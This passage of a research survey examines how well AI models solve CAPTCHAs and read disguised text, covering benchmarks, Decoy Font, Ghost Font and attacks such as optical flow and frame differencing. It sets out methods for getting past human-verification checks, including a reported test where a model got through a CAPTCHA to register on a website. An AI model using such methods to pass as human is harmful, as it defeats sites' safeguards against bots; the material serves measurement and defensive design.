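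In the same year, Kharlamova and colleagues proposed Spatial CAPTCHA, which generates puzzles that test spatial reasoning. Two puzzle types in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* test similar abilities. One asks which cube a flat pattern folds into, and GPT-5.2 solved one of its five puzzles. The other asks which pictures show the same wire frame from different sides, and none of the models solved any. But even people with a computing background took an average of two minutes on each wire-frame puzzle, about four times as long as on a typical puzzle in the set.

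### Seeing, acting and running out of time

A model's failure on a CAPTCHA doesn't show a website which part of the task went wrong, and the cause affects how long the CAPTCHA will keep working. If the model can't see what a person sees, the CAPTCHA may work until someone builds or trains a better model. If the model sees the answer but clicks in the wrong place, a small piece of extra software may be enough to get past the CAPTCHA.

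Qwen3.5-9B is a clear example of a model failing CAPTCHAs because it doesn't complete the required actions. Before training, it passed 56.6% on the four *CaptchaArena* types that submit the answer automatically, but at most 0.5% on each of the 16 that require a further click on a button. It usually stopped without submitting anything. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the part of the model that handles language, leaving the part that processes images unchanged, and the pass rate rose by about 60 percentage points. Most of the original failures therefore can't have been due to poor image processing.

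Stronger models more often fail to locate things precisely. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to explain its answers on the hardest CAPTCHA types. On Click Order, it generally named the right icons in the right order but gave positions too far from them. In one case, a click landed 40.4 pixels from an icon's centre, when the limit was 40.

On a Place Dot puzzle, GPT-5 described following the green path to its end but gave a point more than 700 pixels away. A model can plausibly explain how to solve a puzzle without having found the answer in the picture, so a good explanation is only weak evidence that it perceived the picture correctly. GPT-5's mistakes on Dice Count look more like errors of perception. Its totals on four puzzles were 9 to 26 too high, probably because it counted the sides of some dice as well as the tops.

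*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in a simulated browser. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 90.0% of the puzzles on plain pages. It passed 79.2% when the researchers added distracting content, and 62.0% on harder versions of five of the types. Some websites could also check how the user reached the answer.

Scores dropped most when the agent had to answer correctly and also click and drag in the way the puzzle is meant to be solved, such as by dragging a slider continuously or clicking near the middle of a target. On the eight puzzle types with such rules, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, GPT-5.4 from 65.8% to 26.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.3% to 45.0%. These rules test behaviour more than perception, and an attacker could try to meet them with software that imitates human mouse movements. They are also useful only if ordinary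 users meet them without trying.

Conventional software can also do some of the visual work. Pogorelec's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (September 2026) describes a test by two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences, who collected rotation puzzles from real websites. In these puzzles, the user turns the middle of a photo until it fits the surrounding ring. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven of ten and took 67 seconds. GPT-4o and Grok solved one each, about what guessing would achieve with eight possible answers. A script based on decades-old mathematics solved all ten, in 0.006 seconds each.

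The researchers then let the models call the script. GPT-4o and Grok passed on its answers and got a perfect score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost a fifth of its score by replacing correct answers with its own. In one puzzle, the picture fitted best at about 129 degrees, but the website accepted only multiples of 45, so the script rightly proposed 135. Gemini described the picture as still slightly off and changed the answer. Ten puzzles are too few to rank the models. Gemini's failure does little to protect a website, because an attacker who has the script can leave out the model.

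Claude Mythos 5, one of the most capable models of 2026, had trouble with CAPTCHA time limits. In September, Anthropic described tests in which the model had to get past a CAPTCHA to register on a website. The transcript of its reasoning runs to 1,022 pages, according to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026). One puzzle asked for the picture that didn't match the others. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage describing how the model repeatedly went over the same images and questioned its conclusions until the challenge expired. The model also had difficulty recognizing that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

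According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), the model read a text CAPTCHA correctly and spent its time on the odd-one-out puzzles, some of which showed nearly identical animals. Even after it learned to solve them, the website kept rejecting its answers because the model reasoned for more than two minutes and the challenge expired. It got through once it worked faster. These details count against Dellinger's (2026) claim, in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, that the episode proves machines find squiggly letters hard to read.

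In this single case, the CAPTCHA delayed the model but didn't stop it. Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in these benchmarks, completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. Even if the reports are right, the game is a weak substitute for a proper test because anyone can replay it without limit.

Models' slow reasoning gives websites some protection for now. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, models with high reasoning settings could take 16 to 77 minutes on a complex puzzle, while people needed 31 seconds on average. But a 31-second time limit would shut out everyone slower than average, and even a two-minute limit would stop many people from finishing the wire-frame puzzles.

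## Why do models miss blurred, layered or cut-up text?

Disguised text requires no clicking or dragging, so it tests perception more directly than most CAPTCHAs do. When the text is blurred or layered, sharp detail elsewhere in the picture interferes with the soft shapes that form the letters. Researchers understand this failure fairly well, and one team has mostly fixed it in a small model through training. They understand much less about why models fail on sharp letters that have been cut up and recombined.

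### Two pictures in one frame

Mathematically, any picture is a sum of wave patterns that alternate between light and dark. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of times it alternates across the image. Soft shading consists mostly of low frequencies, while thin lines and sharp edges need high ones.

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, used this to put two pictures in the same frame. They kept only the low frequencies of one picture and only the high frequencies of the other, and added the results:

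H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

Here I₁ and I₂ are the two pictures written as frequencies. The filter G₁ lets low frequencies through, and the filter 1 − G₂ lets high ones through. Each filter has a cut-off, the frequency at which it halves the strength of a wave. The illusion works best with a gap between the cut-offs, such as 16 cycles per image for the soft picture and 48 for the sharp one. A viewer sees the sharp picture up close but the soft one from a few metres away, because the eye can't resolve the fine detail at that distance.

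Shrinking the image has the same effect as stepping back. A cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel, so an image N pixels wide can hold at most N/2 cycles. At 512 pixels, the limit is 256 cycles and both pictures fit. At 64 pixels, the limit is 32, so nearly all of the sharp picture disappears and the soft one remains.

People can miss a layer too. Oliva and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people named the soft picture when a hybrid image was shown for 30 milliseconds, and the sharp one when it was shown for 150 milliseconds. They did not notice that there were two pictures. But a person with more time can squint, lean back and look again.

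The 2006 paper includes a "private font", with sharp letters over a coarse texture that resembles text. The letters were readable from less than a metre away but not from two metres, so people standing further off couldn't read the user's screen. Decoy Font reverses this design by putting the real message in the soft layer.

### Decoy Font

Mixfont based Decoy Font's soft letters on DejaVu Sans Mono, a fixed-width typeface. Dezeen reports that balancing the line thickness, blur and spacing took many attempts. Mixfont's web tool lets users encode a specific message, while the downloadable version produces gibberish outlines, which some chatbots treated as suspicious. In Lu's own demonstrations, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 both read BINGE SHOWS in a picture whose soft letters spell SLEEP EARLY.

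Folta's *A new font promises to hide your text from AI* quotes Mixfont's explanation that most AI systems read an image's pixels "up close". This comparison is helpful but doesn't really explain the mechanism, because a model has no viewing distance and receives the soft letters along with the outlines.

DecoyBench, a September 2026 test by İncidelen and colleagues, shows that outlines dominate what models read. Each picture pairs an outlined phrase with a soft one that has the same number of words and letters. The phrases average 17 characters. At full size, people read 99.7% of the outlined phrases and almost as many of the soft ones. When the prompt explained the two layers, all six models read at least 94% of the outlined phrases but still almost none of the soft ones. The explanation led some models to give more answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 1.02 phrases per picture to 1.87, but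 its answers for the soft layer were nearly always wrong.

This comparison somewhat favors people, who could take as long as they liked and view the pictures from any distance. They could also squint, in effect using a tool of their own, while the models had one fixed view. On the shrunken pictures, people read 98.7% of the soft phrases, about as many as the models did. The test covers only one style of Decoy Font, in English, so other levels of contrast or blur might give different results.

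### Cut and fused letters

For *Visible Yet Unreadable* (September 2025), Zhang and colleagues made pictures of text without using blur or shading. They cut the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms in half horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined halves of different characters. They also took 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", and printed the first four letters in red and the last four in green, on top of each other.

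Ten native speakers read everything correctly. On the Chinese idioms, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best exact score of any model, at 5.2%, and GPT-5 reached 5.0%. On the English words, GPT-5 did best with about 20%. The prompt explained the disguise to the models but wrongly described the halves of the English words as "diagonally fused", so a more accurate prompt might have helped. A simple colour filter should also separate most of the red letters from the green ones, so the English version would probably be easy to break with tools.

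A filter for the Chinese idioms is harder to think of, because the reader has to work out which halves belong together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models lack people's knowledge of how characters are composed. Their results are consistent with this but don't test it directly.

Trying again helps little. In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 40 pictures of fused Chinese characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2.5% on the first try and 5% within 32 tries. When shown three worked examples, it solved 7.5% on the first try and 20% within 32.

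Newer models have not closed the gap. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun et al., 2026) tested 11 models in November 2026 on idioms fused into a single character. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the best score on the easier set, at 1.0%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored best on the harder set, at 7.7%. However, people scored only 62.9% on a sample of the easier set and 42.9% on a sample of the harder set, so these pictures don't meet the first requirement, that people can read them.

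### Words painted into a scene

Image generators have made it easy to hide a word in an ordinary-looking picture. The user supplies the word as a black-and-white pattern and a description such as "a city street at sunset". An add-on called ControlNet then steers the generator so that the light and dark areas of the street follow the letters. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) used this method for a set of pictures called HC-Bench and found that ControlNet's strength setting had to lie between 1.2 and 1.4. At lower settings people couldn't see the hidden content, and at higher ones the scene looked unnatural.

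Pu and colleagues used a similar method to hide English words in 394 scenes. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 8.4%, while people read 82.9% of a sample. The researchers prompted the models to describe each picture in detail and named only the kind of target to look for, so a model could also lose points by describing the scene without mentioning the hidden word.

The models did far better when the image had no scene besides the target. Pu and colleagues also turned photos of animals into sparse black-and-white patches. All 11 models named more than half of these animals correctly, and GLM-5V-Turbo named 88.2%, compared with 71.4% for people. Models can therefore recognize a shape from scattered fragments. The difficulty seems to arise when a second, more obvious picture is in the same place.

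Newer models aren't reliably better at reading disguised pictures. Averaged over 12 kinds, GPT-4o scored 21.6%, GPT-5.1 scored 22.3% and the newer GPT-5.5 only 15.6%. Much of that drop came from animals drawn with typed symbols, where the score fell from 44.6% with GPT-5.1 to 0.9% with GPT-5.5. This may reflect how GPT-5.5 describes pictures more than what it can perceive. Gemini Flash improved slightly between versions 2.5 and 3.5, from 19.0% to 21.9%.

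### What a model registers before it answers

Peng and colleagues give the most detailed diagnosis, and call the disguise in their moderation pictures Squint Text. They collected pictures that a reviewing model had already missed, so selection partly explains other models' low scores. The gap is still large, with people scoring 98.6 ANLS and four leading models scoring between 8 and 24.

The researchers used probes to find out where in Qwen3.5-9B the letters get lost. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of a picture from the numbers inside the model, without changing the model. Its score, called AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

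To test whether probes could detect hidden text in a picture, the researchers generated 500 pairs of scenes, one with text and one without. They made both pictures in a pair with the same software, because pictures made in different ways gave the probe an irrelevant clue and inflated its score. The probes scored 0.956 to 0.981. On identifying the hidden characters, the best scores were only 0.718 for ten Chinese characters and 0.612 for ten Latin letters. So the model encodes the presence of text, even when it answers that the picture contains none, but it encodes only weakly what the text says.

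The location of the tokens also matters. A probe scored 0.774 when it used only the tokens on the strokes of the letters, and 0.684 when it used the same number of tokens drawn at random from the area around the text. So some of the evidence is present in the model but mixed with irrelevant information from the rest of the picture.

The researchers then tested whether fine detail was masking the letters. Blurring the original pictures raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.4 to 39.3 without changing the number of tokens. Cutting the tokens from a typical 400 to 64 gave 29.2, and adding a strong blur at 64 tokens gave 67.0. Increasing the contrast didn't help (25.9). These results support the masking explanation, but they don't rule out a separate benefit from having fewer tokens, because reducing the tokens also removes some detail.

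The model's mistakes also changed when it received a copy at one-eighth scale along with the original. In one example, its wrong guesses for a Chinese character shifted from characters that sound similar towards characters that look similar, which suggests that it was relying more on the picture and less on its knowledge of the language. The overall score rose from 26.5 to 59.0.

### Training a model to read the original

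Peng and colleagues wanted the model to read as if it had the shrunken copy, but from the original alone. Their method works like this:

1. They make two copies of Qwen3.5-9B. One of them, the teacher, never changes. The other, the student, learns.
2. The student receives an original picture and writes out the text as well as it can. It makes eight attempts at each picture.
3. The teacher receives the same picture, a copy at one-eighth scale and the correct answer. For each point in the student's attempt, it gives probabilities for the next token.
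4. The training software adjusts the student so that its own probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The distance between the two sets of probabilities, P for the teacher and Q for the student, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q).

The sums run over the possible next tokens. The result is zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information than the correct answer alone, because they also show which other characters would fit the blurred shape.

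Training on 5,905 examples raised the student's score on the original pictures from 26.5 to 88.6, compared with 72.5 for ordinary training on the correct answers. The researchers then varied what the teacher received to see which part of the method mattered.

| Given to the teacher besides the original picture | Student's ANLS after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.0 |
| Correct answer | 41.8 |
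| Shrunken copy | 54.7 |
| Shrunken copy and correct answer | 88.6 |
| Shrunken copy of a different picture, and correct answer | 78.6 |
| Shrunken copy and wrong answer | 64.0 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the shrunken copy has to match the picture. But matching accounts for only 10 of the 47 points that the copy adds beyond the correct answer alone, so most of its benefit must have another source. The second image may make the teacher less likely to answer that there is no text. In 123 cases where the student was about to give an empty answer, a teacher with only the correct answer favoured the right opening in 13, while a teacher that also had the matching shrunken copy favoured it in 106.

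Learning the new skill made the model somewhat worse at older ones. Its score on questions about scanned documents fell from 95.9 to 93.0, and its score on a general test of reading text in images fell from 879 to 833. Ordinary training lowered the document score much further, to 64.7. The method also depends on a competent teacher. It raised InternVL 3.5-8B's score from 12.1 to 73.4, but Ministral 3-3B's only from 6.9 to 12.5, because the teacher often failed to use the answer it was given.

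### Is the information missing or just unread?

The model couldn't read the text, and most of the improvement came from changing how it processes images. When Peng and colleagues trained only the language part of Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 29.3, compared with 71.1 when they trained only the image part. By contrast, in *CaptchaArena*, training only the language part was enough to fix most of the same model's failures on CAPTCHAs, because it had mostly failed to submit its answers.

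Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 150 pictures with hidden text, its score rose from 0% to 86.7% when they trained only the image part, but stayed at 0% when they trained only the language part. They draw the much broader conclusion that the architecture itself causes the failure. They argue that a model turns the picture into a form suited to language before it starts to reason, and loses spatial detail that reasoning in words cannot recover.

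There is good evidence for the narrower claim that thinking for longer won't recover letters the image part barely registered. But the claim about architecture looks too strong, since Peng and colleagues got most of the way to human scores without changing it. Using probes, they also found that the letters were about equally easy to identify before and after the step that merges neighbouring patches for the language part, so the information isn't lost at that step.

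Gao and colleagues' best argument is that their trained models did not improve on disguises in other visual styles, which suggests that the models had memorized particular patterns. Peng and colleagues' model did improve on pictures it had not trained on, going from 1.8% to 44.6% on the hidden words in HC-Bench. However, Li and colleagues made the HC-Bench pictures with a version of the same ControlNet add-on that produced many of the training pictures, so the style was not completely new. A very different disguise may still protect text for a while, until someone collects examples and trains a model on them.

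### When shrinking the picture isn't enough

Tool-assisted reading looks easy in DecoyBench, where shrinking the images from 512 to 64 pixels, or one-eighth scale, was enough for all six models to read the text. Peng and colleagues tried the same reduction on their moderation pictures, as well as a fixed size of 40 by 40 pixels. The scores are ANLS, from October 2026.

| Model | Original | One-eighth scale | 40 by 40 pixels |
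|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 88.6 | 49.6 | 76.1 |

Decoy Font has a single, regular design, so the same amount of shrinking works for every picture. The moderation pictures vary in style and layout, and some have several lines of text or angled text. Shrinking that removes the distracting detail from one picture may destroy the letters in another. Even the trained model did worse on the shrunken copies than on the originals.

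The commercial models failed in different ways. When the images were shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels, Claude Opus 5 gave fewer empty answers than on the originals (162 instead of 437) but more completely wrong ones (607 instead of 307). Shrinking apparently helped it notice the text but not read the characters. GPT-6 Astra mostly replied that it couldn't read or view the image, and did so more often as the images got smaller, but these replies are weak evidence of what it could perceive.

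How each service handles small pictures may also matter. Peng and colleagues describe preprocessing that enlarges both kinds of shrunken picture to about 256 by 256 pixels, or 64 tokens. A picture of 40 by 40 pixels would give Claude only four tokens under the rule in Anthropic's developer guide, unless it was enlarged first. Language may also play a part, because nearly all of the pictures mix Chinese characters with Latin letters. On the original pictures, Claude did as well as Qwen3.5-9B on the Latin letters but much worse on the Chinese characters.

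In an earlier test, Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that shrinking pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels raised the scores of 11 models on hidden words, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from almost zero to between 91% and 100%. When Peng and colleagues tried HC-Bench with newer models, the scores at one-eighth scale were only 12.5% to 33.9%. The earlier test may have been more lenient, because a model that failed a direct question was asked a second one that named the hidden word, and it could say yes to that without reading anything. The pictures are also hard for people, as two readers who were free to squint recovered only 35.7% of the words on average.

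A model can learn to choose the right image operation for each picture. In *VACoT*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to alter an image and look at the result before answering. The model could crop, shrink, enlarge, rotate, flip or smooth the image, or trace its edges. The training rewarded correct answers and discouraged long strings of unnecessary operations. In December 2025, the trained model scored 74.1% on the hidden words in HC-Bench, up from 4.5%.

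Xu and colleagues also collected 100 questions about text that leading models tend to misread. Their small model answered 55% correctly on the first try, compared with 17% for GPT-5. Its score fell to 22% when it was told not to use its tools, so most of its advantage came from changing the images. Requiring GPT-5-mini to process each image before answering raised its score only from 13% to 23%, because it often picked an unsuitable operation.

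## Can motion hide text from models?

A blurred or layered picture still contains the hidden letters, so a filter or some training can bring them out. Text made of moving noise is harder to recover because no single frame contains the letters. Models that look at the frames one by one score zero or close to chance on it, and the first attempts to train them to read it failed. But a short program that compares neighbouring frames can turn the text into an ordinary picture, which models can often read.

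### Letters made of moving noise

People tend to see things that move together as one object, a tendency psychologists call common fate. A moth that matches the bark it sits on is hard to find until it walks. Then its markings move together while the bark stays still, and it stands out even though its colours haven't changed.

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, used common fate to write words. Their program needs a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the letters, and two sheets of random black and white speckles. Inside the letters it shows one sheet sliding up, and everywhere else it shows the other sheet sliding down. The brightness of the pixel in column x and row y of frame t is

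F(x, y, t) = N₁(x, y + vt) inside the letters,

F(x, y, t) = N₂(x, y − vt) everywhere else.

N₁ and N₂ are the two sheets, v is the speed in pixels per frame, and the row numbers wrap around at the edge of the picture. The letters stay still and only the speckles move, so a paused frame looks like plain noise.

A strip of 12 pixels is enough to show how a program can undo this. Suppose the strip crosses one stroke of a letter at positions 5 to 8, with 1 for white and 0 for black. The noise in this example slides sideways so that the strip fits on one line. Between the two frames, the background moves one place to the right and the noise inside the stroke moves one place to the left.

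| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Frame 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Frame 1, moved one place right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Differs from frame 2? | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |

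Neither frame alone shows where the stroke is. Comparing them directly doesn't help, because they differ at positions 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 11. Shifting frame 1 one place to the right, with its last pixel wrapping to the front, makes the backgrounds match, so only the stroke still differs. Repeating this for every row reveals the whole letter.

Real noise is less regular than this strip. With equal amounts of black and white, about half of the pixels inside a letter would match by accident, so a program has to average over neighbouring pixels or over several pairs of frames. That is usually enough, since the chance of ten independent pixels all matching by accident is 1 in 1,024. The program doesn't need to know the speed, because it can try different shifts and keep the one that leaves the fewest differences. That shift will be the background's motion if the background fills most of the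 picture. Optical flow, which calculates how each part of an image moves between video frames, extends the idea to scenes in which many things move at once.

### Models that see only frames

SpookyBench, the test set from *Time Blindness*, has 451 videos of moving noise, of which 210 show words, 184 show objects and 57 show moving scenes. Six people identified 98.0% of them, while all 29 models scored 0%. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and the newest were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, both from 2025. CVPR, a computer vision conference, published a revised version of the paper in 2026, but it includes no models newer than 2025.

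The prompts told the models that the content was visible only through changes over time, and a longer version explained step by step what to look for. Some models replied with made-up timestamps or repeated part of the prompt. The Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video showed.

People also fail when they see too few frames. Upadhyay and colleagues removed frames from some of the videos and found that three people's accuracy on words fell from 95.8% at 20 frames per second to 35.8% at 10 and to zero at one, which is Gemini's default rate. Low frame rates can't fully explain the models' failure, though, because GPT-4o and three Qwen models scored 0% at every rate up to 30 frames per second.

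Training did not help models read these videos, although it had let them read most of the blurred text in Peng and colleagues' moderation pictures. Upadhyay and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 400 videos for up to 30 passes, and both models still scored 0% on the test videos. Training on 100 or 1,100 videos gave the same result. The researchers also trained two other vision models, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, on the much easier task of deciding whether a video contained anything besides noise. Both stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, even on the videos they had trained on.

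Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the architecture of these models can't process information carried only by motion. That is a strong conclusion to draw from failed training. A large network can normally memorize a hundred labelled videos, so when it doesn't, the training set-up may be at fault. One possible cause is resizing. The original videos are 960 by 540 pixels, with speckles one to three pixels wide, but V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3 trained on clips of 256 by 256. Unless the researchers cropped the videos, each new pixel merged about eight old ones, which would turn much of the fine noise grey. The training sets were also small, although the program that makes the videos can produce any number of them.

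Models read the text much better with the help of tools. The researchers computed optical flow with Farnebäck's method, a classical algorithm with no neural network. They then drew the boundaries between differently moving regions onto the noisy frames and showed the marked frames to two models that had scored 0% on the originals.

| Model, with motion boundaries drawn in | Words | Objects | Moving scenes | All |
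|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% | 70.5% | 1.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 83.3% | 3.5% | 59.1% |

Both models date from 2024, so a newer model would probably score higher with the same help. The moving scenes stayed hard because a person's arms and legs move in different directions, which breaks the boundaries into fragments, a problem that letters don't have.

The choice of motion software matters. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which 40 deep-learning optical-flow models failed to pick out shapes in random dots, while a model of the brain's motion-sensitive cells did as well as people. *GenMatter* (2026) reports a similar failure by FlowSAM, a system that uses motion to separate objects. On 27 displays of moving dots, FlowSAM's results barely correlated with people's judgements (r² = 0.04).

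Developers also have reasons unrelated to hidden text to build motion into their models. *COMET* (2026) gives a video model the differences between frames as a separate input, so the model doesn't have to work out motion from still pictures. *The TIME Machine* (2026) trains a model only on the paths of points in simulated physics scenes. Across a range of video tasks, that model matched or beat V-JEPA 2, which had failed on SpookyBench. Both results weaken the case that this failure is inherent to AI models, though neither shows that such a model can read hidden text.

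### A CAPTCHA made of motion

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced the Motion Vision CAPTCHA, which is made from moving noise. It plays a three-second video in a loop and offers six possible answers. Of its 600 puzzles, 200 show four-character codes, 200 show rotating objects, and 200 show human actions as a few moving points of light. The user only has to choose an option and submit it, which leaves fewer chances for error than many of the moving puzzles in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*.

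Thirty people each tried a sample of the puzzles. Ten models tried every puzzle through Browser-Use: GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, GLM-4.6V, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus. The researchers also made a version of each puzzle without the moving background.

| | Codes | Objects | Actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
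| GPT-5.4, the best of the ten | 17.0% | 16.5% | 17.0% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, background removed | 99.0% | 75.5% | 29.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Seven of the ten models scored exactly 13.5% on the codes. Random guessing would be unlikely to produce identical scores, so these models probably couldn't read the codes and clicked the same option every time. GPT-5.4 reached 20.8% when it used a built-in computer-control system instead of Browser-Use, which is still not much better than guessing.

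Without the moving background, seven of the ten models read at least 96% of the codes. The background had therefore been hiding the codes, and neither the webpage nor the answer format can explain the earlier failure. But models mostly failed to recognize the actions even on an empty background, so they seem to have trouble interpreting a few moving points as a person.

The agents worked only from screenshots and page actions. An agent that takes a screenshot every few seconds gets unrelated pictures of noise, so even a model with excellent motion vision would probably fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test without the browser, giving each model ten frames per second. The scores rose only to between 17.0% and 20.9%. All ten scores were slightly above chance, so the models may have detected a little of the signal. Ten frames per second may still be too few, since people on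 SpookyBench could read only about a third of the words at that rate.

Neither test allowed the attack a bot operator would most likely try, which is recording the video and running optical flow on it. The codes should be especially vulnerable to this because their dots drift one way and the background dots drift the other, as in the 12-pixel strip. The researchers also didn't train a model on the puzzles. They write that they don't claim machines will always be incapable of solving them, yet they call motion perception a robust foundation for telling people from machines. To support that second claim, they would need evidence that the puzzles withstand both optical flow and a model trained on them.

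With six answer options, a bot that guesses also has a 42% chance of passing at least one of three fresh puzzles. Asking people to type the answer would fix this for codes, but not for objects or actions, which have few possible answers.

### Ghost Font

In July 2026, shortly before Decoy Font, Mixfont's Eric Lu released Ghost Font, which turns a short message into a video of moving dots. As Popular Science explains, the dots inside the letters move up and the rest move down. Every frame also contains the faint decoy text "written in Ghost Font" for models that search still frames for text. Lu reported that neither Claude Fable nor GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the real message. A Creative Bloq journalist tried ChatGPT and Gemini, and both found only the decoy.

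Critical Playground's *Ghost Font Rethinks Machine Vision* reports that Lu doesn't present Ghost Font as encryption or a security tool, and that its documentation acknowledges that optical flow can recover the message. Deccan Chronicle's *This New 'Ghost Font' Cannot Be Detected by AI, Says Creator* (2026) reports that he did suggest CAPTCHAs might use it. Lu had turned to motion because he thought models could already read text disguised in still images. He told Dezeen (*Decoy Font by Mixfont*, 2026) that Ghost Font was a way to test what models would easily solve, and that Decoy Font grew out of these attempts.

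Users soon reported that models had decoded Ghost Font. Tom's Guide's *Someone created a 'Ghost Font' that humans can read but AI can't* mentions developers who got models to read the text after explaining the illusion or letting the model analyse the video frame by frame. In online discussions, one user said that GPT-5.6 had computed optical flow from a recording without any hint about the method. Another posted a program, credited to Claude Fable, that lined up the background in neighbouring frames and subtracted one frame from the other.

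These reports are anecdotes, and some of the claimed successes were mistakes. The website's sample message was "Ghost Font", so a model that found only the decoy could appear to be right. Some people made the same error because they could see only the decoy on their screens. Users also had little reason to post failures, so we can't tell from these reports how often a model succeeds.

A proper test would give several named models the same random messages, with and without code tools, and count the exact answers. SpookyBench and Motion Vision CAPTCHA both left out code tools. The closest evidence is *Solve Vision with Code* (November 2026), which found that agents that inspect pixels and write their own programs are better at visual reasoning than video models. That makes the user reports more believable, but it doesn't provide a pass rate for Ghost Font. The optical-flow result on SpookyBench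 already shows that analyzing pixels with code works on this kind of text.

Ghost Font also has drawbacks for human readers. Popular Science notes that it works only for very short messages, is unpleasant to look at and is probably useless for people with visual disabilities.

### The attack on NuCaptcha

Software could read moving text more than a decade before Ghost Font. Around 2012, a commercial service called NuCaptcha delivered millions of video CAPTCHAs a day. It asked people to type three red characters that rotated as they moved across a scene such as a beach. Xu, Reynaga and colleagues tried two attacks on it in *Security Analysis and Related Usability of Motion-based CAPTCHAs*, work from 2012 that they extended in 2013.

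The simpler attack did not use the motion. It took ten random frames, picked out the red pixels, divided them into three parts and combined the readings from all ten frames. It solved 36.3% of 4,000 puzzles. NuCaptcha's characters were visible in every frame, so the video gave the attacker several views of the same code.

The better attack used the motion:

1. It found sharp corners in the picture and followed them from frame to frame.
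2. It discarded corners that soon disappeared, which mostly belonged to the background, and kept those whose rotation set them apart from the other text.
3. It grouped corners that stayed the same distance from each other, since these had to be on the same character.
4. It identified each character with a small neural network, covered up the one it was surest of, and repeated the process on the rest.

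The third step is a software version of common fate. The attack solved 77.0% of 200 puzzles, within the 75% to 90% range that the researchers cite for people. It cost about 50 cents per 1,000 solved puzzles, compared with about $2 for human solvers at the time.

Xu and colleagues then tried to repair the design by lengthening the code to 23 characters, making the characters overlap heavily, or making them mostly transparent. Each change cut the attack's success to about 5%, but 25 test users solved significantly fewer altered puzzles than standard ones.

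A fourth design resisted the attack better. It drew the characters in black and white noise that was slightly darker along their edges, and mixed fresh noise into every frame. The attack solved none of 100 puzzles, while people did about as well as on the standard version. With only 100 puzzles, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The attack failed because the speckles kept changing. A program can follow a corner or a patch of noise only if it looks much the same in the next frame. In SpookyBench and Ghost Font, the noise keeps its pattern as it slides, so these newer designs should be easier for classical software to decode than the 2013 design. Changing noise still leaves the edges darker on average, so an attacker could try averaging several frames along the characters' path or training a neural network on examples from the generator. The 2013 result doesn't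 cover either of these attacks.

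## Can altered fonts and documents defeat automated reading?

Altered fonts and documents can disguise the text layer, the character codes stored behind the visible text. Unlike soft shading and moving noise, this leaves the display unchanged, so a model can still read the text from a screenshot. To stop that model too, a designer has to distort the letters themselves, which soon makes them harder for people to read.

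### Stored codes and drawn shapes

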